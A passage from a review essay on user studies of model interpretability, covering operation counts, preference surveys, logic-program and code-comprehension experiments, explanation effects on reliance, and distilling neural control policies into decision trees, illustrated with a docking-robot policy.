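Two flaws in the study are unlikely to change its main result. A survey error ended the session early for anyone given either of two tree inputs, so the results exclude those inputs. They were 2 of 32, and would matter only if they were unusually hard. The statistical tests also treated answers for different models as if they came from different people. A test that compared each person's answers across models would have been more suitable, especially for the four-percentage-point difference between logistic regression and networks on the original output.

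### Counting operations

Slack and colleagues counted a computer's operations because they wanted a measure that works for any type of model. For a tree, the count depends only on the depth of the leaf, with three operations for each question on the path and two at the end.

For logistic regression, it is easier to count the steps on the worksheet. With five inputs, they are:

- 5 multiplications, one for each input
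- 4 additions to combine the results
- 1 addition for the constant
- 4 steps to convert the total into a number between 0 and 1 (reverse its sign, raise 2.7 to that power, add 1, and divide 1 by the result)
- 1 comparison with 0.5

The calculation takes 15 steps with five inputs, or 2n + 5 steps with n inputs. The computer also performs steps such as fetching values, which this count leaves out. Unlike in a tree, the number of steps is the same whatever the input values are, because the calculation never stops early.

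Four of those 15 steps are unnecessary. The converted number is at least 0.5 exactly when the total is at least zero, so participants could have stopped after adding the constant and looked at the sign. The worksheet's instructions instead required the whole conversion and suggested typing the formula into a search engine. Someone who added correctly but mistyped the formula could have given the wrong answer. Part of the gap between trees and equations may therefore come from the worksheet.

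The two-input network in the paper's example takes 47 steps when counted in the same way, compared with 9 for logistic regression on two inputs. (The paper describes the networks as having one hidden layer, but this worksheet has two layers of three units before the output.) Yet accuracy on the original output was only four percentage points lower for networks than for logistic regression. If arithmetic slips had been the main problem, five times as many steps should have lowered accuracy much more. Slack and colleagues suspected that some participants had not understood the worksheets at all. Those participants would do badly on both models, regardless of the number of steps.

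People took longer when the operation count was higher, most clearly for the original output. For trees, accuracy on both kinds of question also fell as the count rose. Operation count and depth are interchangeable here, so this is further evidence that deeper leaves are harder to reach. It also suggests that depth can reduce accuracy when trees are deep enough and readers are not experts.

For logistic regression and networks, accuracy showed no clear trend as the number of operations rose. There was little chance of seeing one, because the data had only two, three or five input features and a given model takes the same number of operations for every input. The two types of model also never had similar numbers of operations, so it is impossible to tell whether networks were harder because they took more operations or because they were networks. The same doubt applies to the suggestion that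 people may struggle above about 100 operations, because only the largest networks took that many. Slack and colleagues acknowledged that they had no other models of that size to compare.

In a shorter workshop version of the paper, Slack and colleagues suggested that the measure could be used to assess other types of model without a user study. The evidence doesn't support that yet, because the measure gives a multiplication the same weight as a comparison with a threshold. Computing time, which Kohler and colleagues used as a stand-in for human effort, has the same weakness.

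### Asking people which model they understand

Some comparisons rely on people's opinions. Allahyari and Lavesson (2011), in *User-Oriented Assessment of Classification Model Understandability*, surveyed users about trees and rule-based models and ranked the models from their answers using the analytic hierarchy process, which combines pairwise judgements. The users judged the trees more understandable.

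This survey is weak support for a general preference for either larger or smaller models. Researchers often cite it as evidence that people can find larger models more understandable, but the paper's own summary reports a negative correlation between complexity and understandability for at least one of the two datasets.

People might still prefer larger models, since longer rules can seem more convincing. They may also judge a model by whether it agrees with what they already believe. Neither reaction shows whether they can work out the model's output. The results of Huysmans and colleagues suggest that enlarging a model to make it more convincing could make it harder to use.

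Recent medical studies still rely on preferences, though some draw cautious conclusions from them. In *Human-Centered design requirements for clinical decision support in cardiac surgery perfusion*, a study of software for staff who run heart-lung machines, participants consistently preferred decision-tree explanations to ones based on probabilities or counterfactuals. The researchers cautioned that they had measured preference, and that it was still unclear whether trees improve understanding or clinical performance. They chose trees for their prototype and highlighted the path that led to each recommendation. This removes the main work of forward simulation, because a clinician can follow the highlighted path to the answer without checking any of the comparisons.

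People's preferences sometimes match their performance, as they did for decision tables in 2011, but in the 1993 study students preferred the format in which they made more mistakes. Researchers can't tell from ratings alone whether the two match, so a study that asks for ratings should also ask people to predict some outputs.

### When several things change at once

The format that did best in these studies often had other advantages. *Multi-Value Rule Sets* (2017) presents rules in which one condition can allow several values, for example "the robot is in the lobby, kitchen or corridor". In a user study, people were more accurate and faster with these models than with competing rule-based ones. The models were also less complex and used fewer input features, so the improvement could come from the new kind of condition, having less to read, or both.

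Comparisons of presentation formats have the same problem. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models* compared three ways of explaining a breast cancer patient's estimated risk from radiotherapy: the raw rules, a radar chart and a list of contributing factors with percentages. The chart and the list also used a new method to weight and group the factors. The researchers said they were evaluating the method and the presentation together, so the study can't separate the effect of the chart from that of processing the rules first.

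Someone choosing between finished models may only need to compare each model together with its presentation. If a hospital has a tree and a logistic regression that perform equally well, it needs to know which one its staff can use, whatever the reason. But the result applies only to those two models as presented, and could change if someone removed the unnecessary steps from the worksheet or doubled the size of the tree.

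Isolating the effect of format requires a more tightly controlled study. An experimenter could take a small policy, such as the docking policy, show people the same readings in each format, with the same names, colours and font size, and measure their accuracy and time. Repeating the test with larger policies would show whether the table loses its advantage as it gains columns.

Equations are harder to compare fairly, because arithmetic is part of the format. A study could give half the participants a calculator that fills in the products and the total, so that they only have to compare the result with zero. If these participants did as well as people with a tree, the arithmetic would explain the gap that Slack and colleagues found. If they still did worse on "what if" questions, it would be more likely that people struggle to see how changing one input affects a weighted sum.

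## Predicting what a program will do

A tree, a table or an equation always gives the same output for the same input. A program can also store values and change them, repeat steps in a loop, do arithmetic, and call functions or named rules defined elsewhere. The reader then has to keep track of the current values as well as their place in the program.

### A docking robot with memory

Under the docking policy, a robot that docks at 20% leaves again at 21%, and a robot in a corner can keep turning without getting out. This version fixes both flaws by storing a flag called `charging` and a counter called `turns` between time steps.

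```
charging = False
turns = 0

def choose_action(battery, obstacle, left_clear):
    global charging, turns      # keep these between steps
    if battery <= 20:
        charging = True
    if battery >= 80:
        charging = False
    if charging:
        return "dock"
    if obstacle > 0.5:
        turns = 0
        return "go forward"
    turns = turns + 1
    if turns > 2:
        return "back up"
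    if left_clear:
        return "turn left"
    return "turn right"
```

The flag switches on at 20% and off at 80%. The counter goes up by one whenever something blocks the robot, and the robot backs up if the counter passes 2. In this trace, the left side is always clear, and the last three columns show the result of each step.

| Step | Battery | Obstacle | `charging` | `turns` | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
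| 1 | 22% | 0.4 m | False | 1 | Turn left |
| 2 | 22% | 0.4 m | False | 2 | Turn left |
| 3 | 22% | 0.4 m | False | 3 | Back up |
| 4 | 20% | 0.7 m | True | 3 | Dock |
| 5 | 50% | 0.7 m | True | 3 | Dock |
| 6 | 80% | 0.4 m | False | 4 | Back up |

The readings are identical in steps 1 to 3, but the action changes at step 3. At step 6, the robot backs up at the first obstacle it meets after charging, because the counter still holds its value from before charging. This is probably a bug, and a reader who sees only the readings for step 6 cannot predict it.

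With memory, a policy takes the state s and the stored values m, and returns an action a and new stored values m′:

(a, m′) = π(s, m)

An experimenter can print m next to the readings, which makes the task a single decision again, with five inputs. Step 3 then takes five checks and an addition, whereas the original tree never needs more than three checks. If the experimenter prints only the earlier readings, the reader has to work out m from them, which is harder.

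Loops and function calls also add to what a reader must remember. If the robot had eight distance sensors, a loop could find the nearest obstacle by comparing each reading with the smallest so far. The reader would have to remember that smallest value and their place in the list through eight passes. A function call sends the reader to another part of the program, and they have to remember where to return.

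### Family trees and made-up chemistry

The most relevant experiments on named rules used logic programs, which consist of facts and if-then rules about relations. Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018), in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*, showed people programs like one that defines "grandparent" under the uninformative name p. In plain English, its two versions read:

X is a p of Y if X is the father of someone who is the father of Y, the father of someone who is the mother of Y, the mother of someone who is the mother of Y, or the mother of someone who is the father of Y.

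With a named sub-rule:
X is a p of Y if X is a p1 of someone who is a p1 of Y.
X is a p1 of Y if X is the father of Y or X is the mother of Y.
```

In the shorter version, p1 means "parent". It is an explicit cognitive chunk, like the named concepts in the alien experiments.

In April 2016, 78 cognitive science students who had taken a course in Prolog, the language of these programs, worked through four such programs. For each program they answered seven questions, such as whether p holds between Jake and Harry. Some students saw the words "father" and "mother", and others saw q1 and q2 instead. Some had to think of a meaningful name for p before answering, and others afterwards. Each student saw the sub-rule in two of the four programs.

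Muggleton and colleagues defined comprehensibility as people's accuracy once they no longer see the program. In their experiment, however, the program appeared again with the questions, so the scores measure how well people apply a program they can see. The average scores below are calculated from the published subgroup averages.

| Program | Conditions, written out | Conditions, with sub-rule | Average score out of 7 |
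|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 4 | 4 | 5.7 |
| Grandparent | 8 | 4 | 5.9 |
| Great-grandparent | 24 | 5 | 6.2 |
| Ancestor | 6 | 5 | 4.2 |

The longest program had the highest score. The hardest was "ancestor", which is short but recursive, meaning that its definition refers to itself: X is an ancestor of Y if X is a parent of Y, or if X is a parent of some Z who is an ancestor of Y. To check whether Jake is an ancestor of Bob, a reader starts with Jake's children, Alice and John. If the reader tries Alice first, they have to check whether she is an ancestor of Bob, so they look at her children, Ted and Megan. Ted is Bob's father, so the answer is yes. Meanwhile, the reader has to remember that John and Megan are still unchecked.

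Half of the students gave "ancestor" a wrong name, and they averaged 3.1 out of 7. Random guessing would give about 3, so many of them may not have understood the program at all. Everyone saw "ancestor" last, so tiredness may have lowered the scores.

The sub-rule did not help in general. The clearest sign of a benefit was for "great-grandparent". Students who saw q1 and q2 and named p after answering scored about 1.6 points higher with the sub-rule (p-value 0.09). This is weak evidence because each version had only about ten students, but the difference appeared where the sub-rule shortened the program most.

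Students who took longer to study a program tended to score lower (correlation −0.38). Long study times therefore reflected difficulty more than care.

A second experiment, in December 2016, disguised the grandparent program as chemistry. It tested what Donald Michie called ultra-strong machine learning, in which a system's output improves people's performance beyond what they achieve by studying examples alone. A group of 22 students first tried to find the rule from examples, and only one succeeded. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7. They then saw four rules that a learning program had found, and averaged 5.24 on equivalent questions. Another 21 students, who saw the rules straight away, averaged 4.33.

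The rules clearly helped, but the score of 1.76 makes the improvement look larger than it was, because it is well below what guessing would give. Students must often have chosen "don't know". Compared with guessing, the rules added about 1.3 to 2.2 points. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) says the result shows that people could apply a definition they could not reliably work out for themselves. That is true on average, but students still got 25% to 38% of the answers wrong with four short rules in front of them.

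### Explanations that made people worse

A learned rule can also hinder people. In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) disguised noughts and crosses as a game about capturing islands and resources. Participants chose moves in 15 positions, studied nine examples, then chose moves in rotated or flipped versions of the original positions. One group also saw explanations of the examples, based on a program that had learned to play. The explanations were not shown during the final test, so people had to remember the strategy, which makes the task different from forward simulation.

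The main analysis covered 58 online participants with middling initial scores, half of whom received explanations. The explanations made no clear difference in positions that could be won in one move. In positions that took two moves, people with explanations did better than those without (p = 0.028). In positions that took three, people did worse after studying the explanations than before (p = 0.005).

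Ai and colleagues explain this with a "cognitive window". A rule helps only if it is small enough to learn and takes less effort to apply than solving the problem directly. They express the size limit as the number of programs a learner might have to consider:

B = mⁿ · p^((1 + j)n)

Here n is the number of rules, m is the number of templates for a rule, p is the number of basic relations, and j is the largest number of conditions in a rule. In the game, m = 4, p = 2 and j = 2, so B = 32ⁿ. Two rules give 1,024 possible programs, four give about a million, and the seven needed for a three-move win give about 34 billion. Judging by their written descriptions of the strategy, online participants could manage about two rules and students about four. The one-move rule was within these limits, but applying it took as much effort as looking for the winning move.

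The three-move result isn't an independent test of this theory, because the size limits came from written answers in the same set of experiments. It also rests on a single strategy. A separate sample of nine students was too small to be conclusive, and three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect. The size limit is also probably higher for people who can look at the program instead of having to memorise it.

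### Why a named concept can help or hinder

In the alien experiments of Lage and colleagues, naming chunks slowed readers by 8 to 13 seconds, whereas in the family-tree experiment the sub-rule may have improved accuracy for readers of "great-grandparent". These findings don't necessarily conflict, because looking up a name can take longer and still prevent mistakes.

Reuse probably explains part of the difference. Each alien chunk appeared only twice, whereas in "great-grandparent" the sub-rule replaced 24 conditions with 5. In "grandfather", the sub-rule didn't reduce the number of conditions, and there is no sign that it generally helped.

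The effect of familiar concepts is harder to judge. The label p1 is no more informative than "windy" is for a coughing alien, but it stands for a concept that everyone already has. Once readers recognise it as "parent", they don't need the definition again. Students who named a program correctly scored 1.0 to 2.7 points higher than those who named it wrongly, but good readers may be better at both tasks, and asking students to name the program first did not raise their scores. Using "father" and "mother" instead of q1 and q2 helped, though the effect was statistically significant for only one of the four programs.

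Readers could see the definitions in both sets of experiments, but they didn't use them equally often. The alien rules changed with every question, so each look-up helped with only one answer, while the students answered seven questions about each program. If looking up a name takes 10 seconds and knowing it saves 2 seconds per question, the reader recovers the time after five questions. An operator who reads the same policy every day is more like the students.

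Learning a strategy's concepts beforehand may also help. Ai and colleagues taught everyone what a "pair" was (two marks in line with an empty third place) before the training examples, and the two-move strategy used this concept. But no one saw a strategy written without pairs, so the experiment doesn't show how much the concept contributed. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (Ai and Langer, 2022) found that novices understood a sorting algorithm better when they learned its concepts in order of increasing complexity.

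The wording of the explanation may matter too. *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), a follow-up to the 2018 paper, compared how people learned from explanations produced with language models, from explanations written by experts, and without help. It concluded that the generated explanations were not yet good enough to teach people a strategy.

In a policy program, the concepts most worth naming are therefore familiar ones that the program uses several times. In the docking policy, "blocked" would qualify if many rules depended on it. A proper test would vary familiarity, reuse and practice separately, which neither group did.

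### Conditions, loops and negation

Software engineers have run similar experiments on ordinary code. In *Syntax, Predicates, Idioms* (first published in 2017), Ajami, Woodbridge and Feitelson asked 220 professional programmers to predict what short pieces of code would print. Most of the code checked whether a number fell within certain ranges, such as 0 to 10, 20 to 30 or 40 to 50, much as a policy might compare sensor readings with thresholds. The experiment was an online game with a countdown, usually of 60 seconds.

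| Easier or standard version | Comparison version | Time for correct answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "If" statements | Loop | 17.8 s / 40.5 s | 21% / 39% |
| Nested "if" statements | One long condition | 19.5 s / 21.2 s | 21% / 14% |
| Ranges checked one after another | Ranges repeatedly split in two | 17.4 s / 21.4 s | 12% / 25% |
| No negation | "Not" around the whole condition | 24.0 s / 26.7 s | 8% / 36% |
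| Loop counting up | Loop counting down | 16.2 s / 20.6 s | 23% / 34% |
| Loop over the whole list | Loop with unusual start or end | 15.5 s / 15.0 s | 23% / 39% |

Even for the "if" statements, about a fifth of answers were wrong, compared with 2.4% for classification in the animal survey by Piltaver and colleagues. The countdown and the repeated comparisons with numbers are likely reasons. Experienced programmers may therefore make mistakes when reading a small threshold policy.

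Nested "if" statements took up many more lines than a single long condition, but the difference in how long people took was not significant after correction for the number of tests. Line count would therefore have been a poor guide to difficulty. The order of the checks mattered more. People were faster and more accurate when the code checked the ranges one after another than when it started in the middle and kept dividing them. One likely reason is that checking the ranges one after another put the thresholds in numerical order.

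The loops were harder partly because some of them also required arithmetic. In one version, each pass compared the number with 10 × 2 × i and 10 × (2 × i + 1), where i is the loop counter, so three passes could take 15 arithmetic operations. Another version avoided this arithmetic by looking up the ranges in a list, but people still took about twice as long on it as on the "if" statements and got it wrong 45% of the time. Looping and looking up values therefore seem to add difficulty too.

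Only some uses of negation caused trouble. A condition meaning "between 0 and 50, but not between 10 and 20 or between 30 and 40" took no longer than the version without negation, but putting "not" around a whole list of alternatives raised the error rate from 8% to 36%. In the docking policy, "not (battery low or left side blocked)" would therefore be worth rewriting as "battery above 20% and left side clear".

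Loops with unusual limits, such as those that started at the second item in a list or stopped before the last, took no longer to read but caused many more errors. Many people probably assumed that the loop covered the whole list, and answered quickly and wrongly. Response times alone would not have revealed this problem. Across all 40 pieces of code, the correlation between time and error rate was only 0.35.

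The results on thresholds, "if" statements and negation apply to almost any policy program. The results on loops matter less for now, since methods such as *DiPRL* produce programs without loops. But if a policy has a counter, the reader has to update `turns` at every time step, much like a loop counter. Neither Ajami and colleagues nor the experiments on logic programs tested values that persist from one decision to the next.

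### Small patterns that mislead

Some mistakes come from a single line. In *Understanding misunderstandings in source code*, Gopstein, Iannacone and colleagues (2017) looked for the smallest pieces of C code that lead programmers to predict the wrong output, which they called "atoms of confusion". They took candidates from a contest for deliberately obscure programs. 73 programmers then worked through about 50 confusing pieces of code by hand, along with plainer versions that did the same thing (Gopstein, *Atoms of Confusion*, 2017). By 2018, the group had confirmed 15 such patterns (NYU Tandon, *What makes confusing code so confusing?*, 2018).

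Confusing code patterns are common in real software. Gopstein, Zhou and colleagues (2018) examined 14 popular C and C++ projects in *Prevalence of Confusing Code in Software Projects* and found that the patterns occur millions of times in programs such as the Linux kernel.

*Unexpected but informative* (2024), a study of brain responses to confusing code, includes a pattern with misleading indentation. A docking policy in C could contain the same trap:

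```
if (battery > 20)
    if (obstacle > 0.5)
        go_forward();
else
    dock();
```

In C, an "else" belongs to the nearest unmatched "if", whatever the indentation, so the robot docks when its battery is fine and something is in the way, and does nothing when its battery is low. The layout suggests that the robot docks when its battery is low. The same layout would have that effect in Python, where indentation determines which "if" an "else" belongs to.

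A replication in Java shows that the results depend heavily on the programming language. *Atoms of Confusion in Java* (2021) tested 132 computer science students and found that they were 2.7 to 56 times more likely to make mistakes when certain patterns were present. The larger figure probably refers to odds, since an error rate above 2% cannot rise 56-fold. *Investigating the Perception and Effects of Misunderstandings in Java Code*, the thesis behind the replication, reports that 7 of the 14 patterns that could be translated into Java caused misunderstandings.

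Operator precedence is one of the patterns that matter in many languages. In C, Java and Python, "left side clear or battery above 50% and obstacle beyond 0.2 m" groups the last two conditions together, and brackets would make the grouping obvious. Automatic type conversion is more of a risk in C. If a C program stores the distance to an obstacle as a whole number, 0.9 m becomes 0, and the robot turns away from open floor. Someone who tests readers on a Python version of a policy should therefore check the code again if the robot runs a C translation.

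## What a good prediction score does and does not show

People usually read a model for some purpose beyond predicting its output, such as catching its mistakes or deciding when to rely on it. Several experiments have tested whether people who predict a model well also do better at these tasks, or whether explanations that help people predict a model also help them with these tasks, and the answer is often no.

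### Knowing the output and knowing the right answer

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, separated three things that a person might know about a case x: the right answer f(x), the model's output g(x), and whether the model is wrong:

z(x) = 1 if f(x) ≠ g(x), otherwise 0

Forward simulation tests only knowledge of g. When the docking robot's sensor misses a glass door, a reader can correctly predict "go forward" from the tree. But the tree contains no information about the door, so the reader can't tell from it that the action is a mistake.

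Chen and colleagues argued formally that explanations based on a model can improve people's knowledge of its outputs, but not their knowledge of the right answers or the model's errors, unless people already understand something about the task. For example, an engineer who knows that a robot's sensor can't detect glass can use the robot's decision tree to work out that it will hit a glass door, while a newcomer could trace the same path through the tree without noticing the problem.

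### Apartment prices

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The models were linear equations, not decision trees, so predicting their output took arithmetic. The simpler one used two features:

price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

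The other model added six features, such as the maintenance fee and the distance to the subway. Some participants saw the model's workings and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, and the two models gave the same rounded predictions for all but one of the test apartments.

In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the selling price themselves. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used two main measures:

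simulation error = |model's prediction − person's guess at that prediction|

deviation = |model's prediction − person's own estimate of the price|

People had the lowest simulation error when the model used two features and they could see its weights. People who saw all the weights of the eight-feature model had the highest error of any group, including those who saw no weights.

Better prediction did not lead people to follow the model more closely. On ordinary apartments, people deviated from the model's predictions about as much with the visible two-feature model as with the hidden eight-feature one (p = 0.5). Following the model more closely would have helped, because its predictions were more accurate on average than people's own estimates.

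To test whether people noticed mistakes, the researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The two-feature model values it at 3 × $350,000 + $726,000 − $260,000, or $1,516,000, because it adds the full amount for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms. People who saw the model's workings stayed closer to this inflated price than people who didn't. The two groups did not differ significantly on a less unusual apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms.

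The other three experiments looked for the reason.

| Experiment | People | Main change | Did people correct large mistakes less when they saw the workings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 2 | 750 | Prices typical of the whole US | Yes, for the three-bathroom apartment |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No clear difference |
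| 4 | 800 | No guessing of the model's prediction, and a warning for some people | Yes without the warning, no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that the extra numbers in the model's visible workings distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. A warning about unusual apartments largely removed the difference, which supports this explanation. Anchoring is another possible reason, since someone who correctly predicts that the model will give about $1.5 million has that figure in mind when making their own estimate. But visible workings still made people worse at correcting the model's prediction in the fourth experiment, where nobody had to guess it.

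The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

A value of 1 means the person adopted the model's price, and 0.5 means they moved halfway toward it. The visible two-feature model and the hidden eight-feature model did not differ significantly on this measure either (p = 0.205).

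Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues list decision trees and rule lists among the models that still need testing. A tree might distract people less than an equation, because they can ignore most of the tree. But it could also narrow their attention to the inputs it tests. For example, someone who traces the docking tree checks the battery, the obstacle and the left side, and might not notice a wet floor.

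### Fat on a plate

*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) argues that prediction tasks force people to study an explanation that they might ignore when making their own decision. It cites the alien experiments by Lage and colleagues as an example.

Two online experiments used the same 24 photos of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's decision. In the other, people saw the AI's recommendation and made the decision themselves. That experiment had 102 participants, of whom 65 saw explanations.

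| | Similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted the AI's decision correctly | 64% | 64% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Decided correctly when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Preferred by people making decisions | 37% | 63% |

Prediction scores were equally good with both kinds of explanation, but people were significantly better at rejecting wrong advice when they saw similar meals. Trust followed the same pattern as preference, which is a reason for caution about the trust ratings in studies of policy trees.

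The evidence on wrong advice is limited because each person saw only about three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation. Overall decision accuracy did not differ significantly between the two kinds of explanation. But Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

The study's prediction task was also an unusual test of simulation. Participants saw each meal's true fat content, so they could have matched the AI about 75% of the time by always giving the right answer, but they averaged 64%. The explanations showed only examples or ingredients, so participants couldn't follow the AI's steps. The study is therefore stronger evidence about predicting from partial explanations than about tracing a complete tree.

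Buçinca and colleagues think attention explains why the tasks gave different results. They also asked 11 people to think aloud while making decisions, and 8 preferred the similar meals, as most people had in the prediction task. Talking through each decision may have made them study the explanations more carefully. The group was small, though, and most were graduate students.

Explanations can make people follow advice more often without making them better at rejecting bad advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people followed correct advice 69.9% of the time without explanations and 74.6% of the time with explanations written in ordinary language. They overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, which was not a significant difference. The effect may depend on the type of explanation. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in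 Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) found that explanations based on input features made people rely on an AI more whether it was right or wrong. Explanations based on examples helped people use correct advice and stay accurate when the AI was wrong, which fits the result for similar meals.

### Right predictions from the wrong rule

A person can also predict well without knowing the model's rule. In Baer and colleagues' 2026 study of highlighted curves, the simulated AI's rule depended on whether a particular stretch of the curve contained a peak or a valley. After the test, participants described the pattern they thought the AI used.

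Of the 51 people who saw fully correct highlighting, 23 predicted with at least 80% accuracy. Of those 23, 12 described the rule correctly and 11 described a wrong pattern or none. Some of the 11 may have learned the right pattern without being able to put it into words. Of the 28 people who scored below 80%, two described the rule correctly.

When the highlighting was 85% correct, 17 people described the rule correctly, but only 8 of them reached 80% accuracy. This suggests that knowing a rule is less useful when the explanation is slightly inaccurate. But the groups are small, and an exact test comparing 12 of 14 with 8 of 17 gives a p-value of about 0.06. The simulated AI was never wrong, so the study can't show whether people who knew the rule would have caught its mistakes.

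Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026), in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, found that people sometimes predicted successfully with the wrong rule. They asked 1,250 people to predict algorithms that rank social media posts. Without seeing the code, participants studied a ranked feed of political posts, practised with feedback, and then chose which of two new posts the algorithm would place higher.

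Eight percent of participants scored at least 80% even though their idea of how the algorithm worked matched it weakly or not at all. One person put shorter posts first and got 87% right, although the algorithm used likes, retweets and views. Two people predicting an algorithm that counted first-person pronouns got nearly everything right by looking at the dates of the posts.

Such shortcuts work only as long as the same coincidences hold. Suppose the docking robot's left side is clear in every test case where an obstacle blocks its path. Someone who believes the robot always turns left at obstacles would get those questions right, but would be wrong when its left side was also blocked. A good test therefore includes cases where plausible but incorrect rules give wrong answers. Counterfactual questions help because changing one input can break a coincidence.

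### Familiar ideas and simple structures

Popowski and colleagues expected people to predict an algorithm well only if its underlying concept came readily to mind, formed a single idea, and worked the way the person would apply it. People averaged 85% on the five algorithms that met all three conditions and 54% on the other 20, where guessing would give 50%. The lowest average among the five was 79.6%, and the highest among the other 20 was 61.6%.

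People did not score higher on algorithms with simpler structures. They did well when the algorithm used a deep-learning model to rank posts by toxicity or a large language model to rate writing quality. They did badly when it just counted first-person pronouns or measured the proportion of punctuation marks that were commas. If we ranked these algorithms by their number of lines or operations, the ones people predicted badly would rank as simpler.

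The number of leaves and question depth can still matter when people read a model. Most people could apply a comma-counting rule if someone showed it to them. In this experiment, the hard part was finding the rule, and people who identified it completely averaged 97.5%. People with a printed model don't have to find the rule, but they still have to trace through it. Structure should therefore matter most when people can see the tree, while familiar concepts should matter more when they have only watched the robot.

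The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met the conditions, and they chose clear-cut cases. Some of the others were deliberately strange, such as one that favoured good or bad writing depending on how many likes a post had. The gap may be smaller in everyday systems.

The results also mean that a high prediction score on a policy tree isn't enough to show that the tree helped. An experimenter could test whether it did by adding a control group that watches the robot but never sees the tree. The difference between the groups' scores would show how much reading the tree improves prediction.

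*The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) defends judging models by their formal properties. It argues that once researchers fix their premises, interpretability is a mathematical property that needs no user study. But it accepts that user studies can disprove the claim that a person can correctly predict a model's behaviour on new inputs. A designer can therefore describe a tree by counting its leaves, but needs evidence from people who read the tree before claiming that operators can predict a robot's behaviour.

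### When prediction is the right test

Baer and colleagues accept that prediction scores may not carry over to decisions made with an AI, but they call the ability to predict a minimal requirement. If an explanation doesn't help people predict an AI in a controlled task where prior knowledge doesn't help, it is unlikely to improve their decisions in practice. This is a good reason to reject explanations that fail the test, but not to rank those that pass. In the food study, the two kinds of explanation led to equal prediction scores, but their effects still differed when the AI was wrong.

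Prediction tasks are also better than decision tasks for studying how easily people read a model. If doctors make better decisions with a tree than with a table, the tree may have been easier to read, or its questions may have reminded them of something they already knew. A decision task mixes these two effects, which an experiment on whether deeper leaves slow readers down needs to keep apart.

Some people need to predict what a system will do as part of their task. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues give the example of field workers who apply a decision rule by hand. Similarly, someone who shares a corridor with the docking robot needs to know which way it will turn, even if that turn is a bad choice.

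A readable model can also help people find mistakes if they look for them. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues designed their unusual apartments by reading the model's equation and noticing how much it added to the price for each bathroom. They say this would have been harder if the equation had been hidden. Their participants saw the same equation, but their task was to estimate prices one apartment at a time. A study of people who check models before use should therefore ask them to find an input that makes the model behave badly, such as the 21% battery level at which the docking robot leaves its charger.

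Buçinca and colleagues acknowledge that realistic tests cost more, and they paid each person $5 for the decision task and $2 for the prediction task. A sensible compromise is to use prediction tests to eliminate models that people can't follow, then test the rest on the real task, with enough cases where the model is wrong to measure whether people notice.

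## Studies in which people predict a control policy's next action

Only a few studies have asked people to predict a policy's next action. In most of them, the policy is a simplified copy of a neural network, so the results depend on both how researchers made the copy and how well people read it.

### Copying a neural network into a tree

To distil a network into a tree, researchers let the trained network control the robot or game character, record each state and the action the network outputs, then fit an ordinary decision tree to those pairs. For the docking robot, one pair might be the state "battery 64%, obstacle 0.3 m away, left side blocked" and the action "turn right".

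Researchers call this method behaviour cloning, and it has a weakness. The tree copies the network imperfectly, so sooner or later it takes a different action and reaches a state that the network would have avoided. A robot that turns the wrong way may end up in a corner, and if the network never drove into corners, the examples contain none. An algorithm called DAgger deals with this by collecting examples in several rounds:

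1. Record the states that the network visits and the actions it takes, and fit a tree to them.
2. Let the tree take control, and record the states that it visits.
3. Look up what the network would have done in each of those states, and add the answers to the examples.
4. Fit a new tree to all the examples so far, and return to step 2.

Kohler and colleagues compared the two methods on simple control tasks and simulated robots, and found that DAgger produced better policies. They also used a variant that gives each state a weight:

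w(s) = V(s) − min Q(s, a)

Here V(s) is the expected total reward when the network acts from state s, Q(s, a) is the expected total reward if it takes action a first, and the minimum is over all actions. The weight is therefore the most reward that one wrong action could lose. It would be large for a docking robot at the top of a staircase and small for one in the middle of an empty room, so training would make the tree match the network most closely near the stairs.

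Researchers can also train a tree directly, as Silva, Gombolay and colleagues did in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees Applied to Reinforcement Learning* (2020). They replaced each yes-or-no question with a gradual one so that training could adjust the whole tree in small steps, then converted the result into an ordinary tree. In their user study, people found a decision tree and a rule list significantly easier to interpret than a neural network. This agrees with what Slack and colleagues found for classifiers, but comparing trees with a network can't show which trees are easier to read than others.

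### A Ms. Pac-Man tree with unnamed inputs

Qian and Zhao (2026; first released in October 2025), in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to predict the actions of a single tree. The tree imitated a network that plays Ms. Pac-Man, an Atari game in which the player eats pellets in a maze and avoids ghosts. Part of the network compresses the screen images into 16 numbers, which are the tree's inputs and are known only as Feature 1 to Feature 16.

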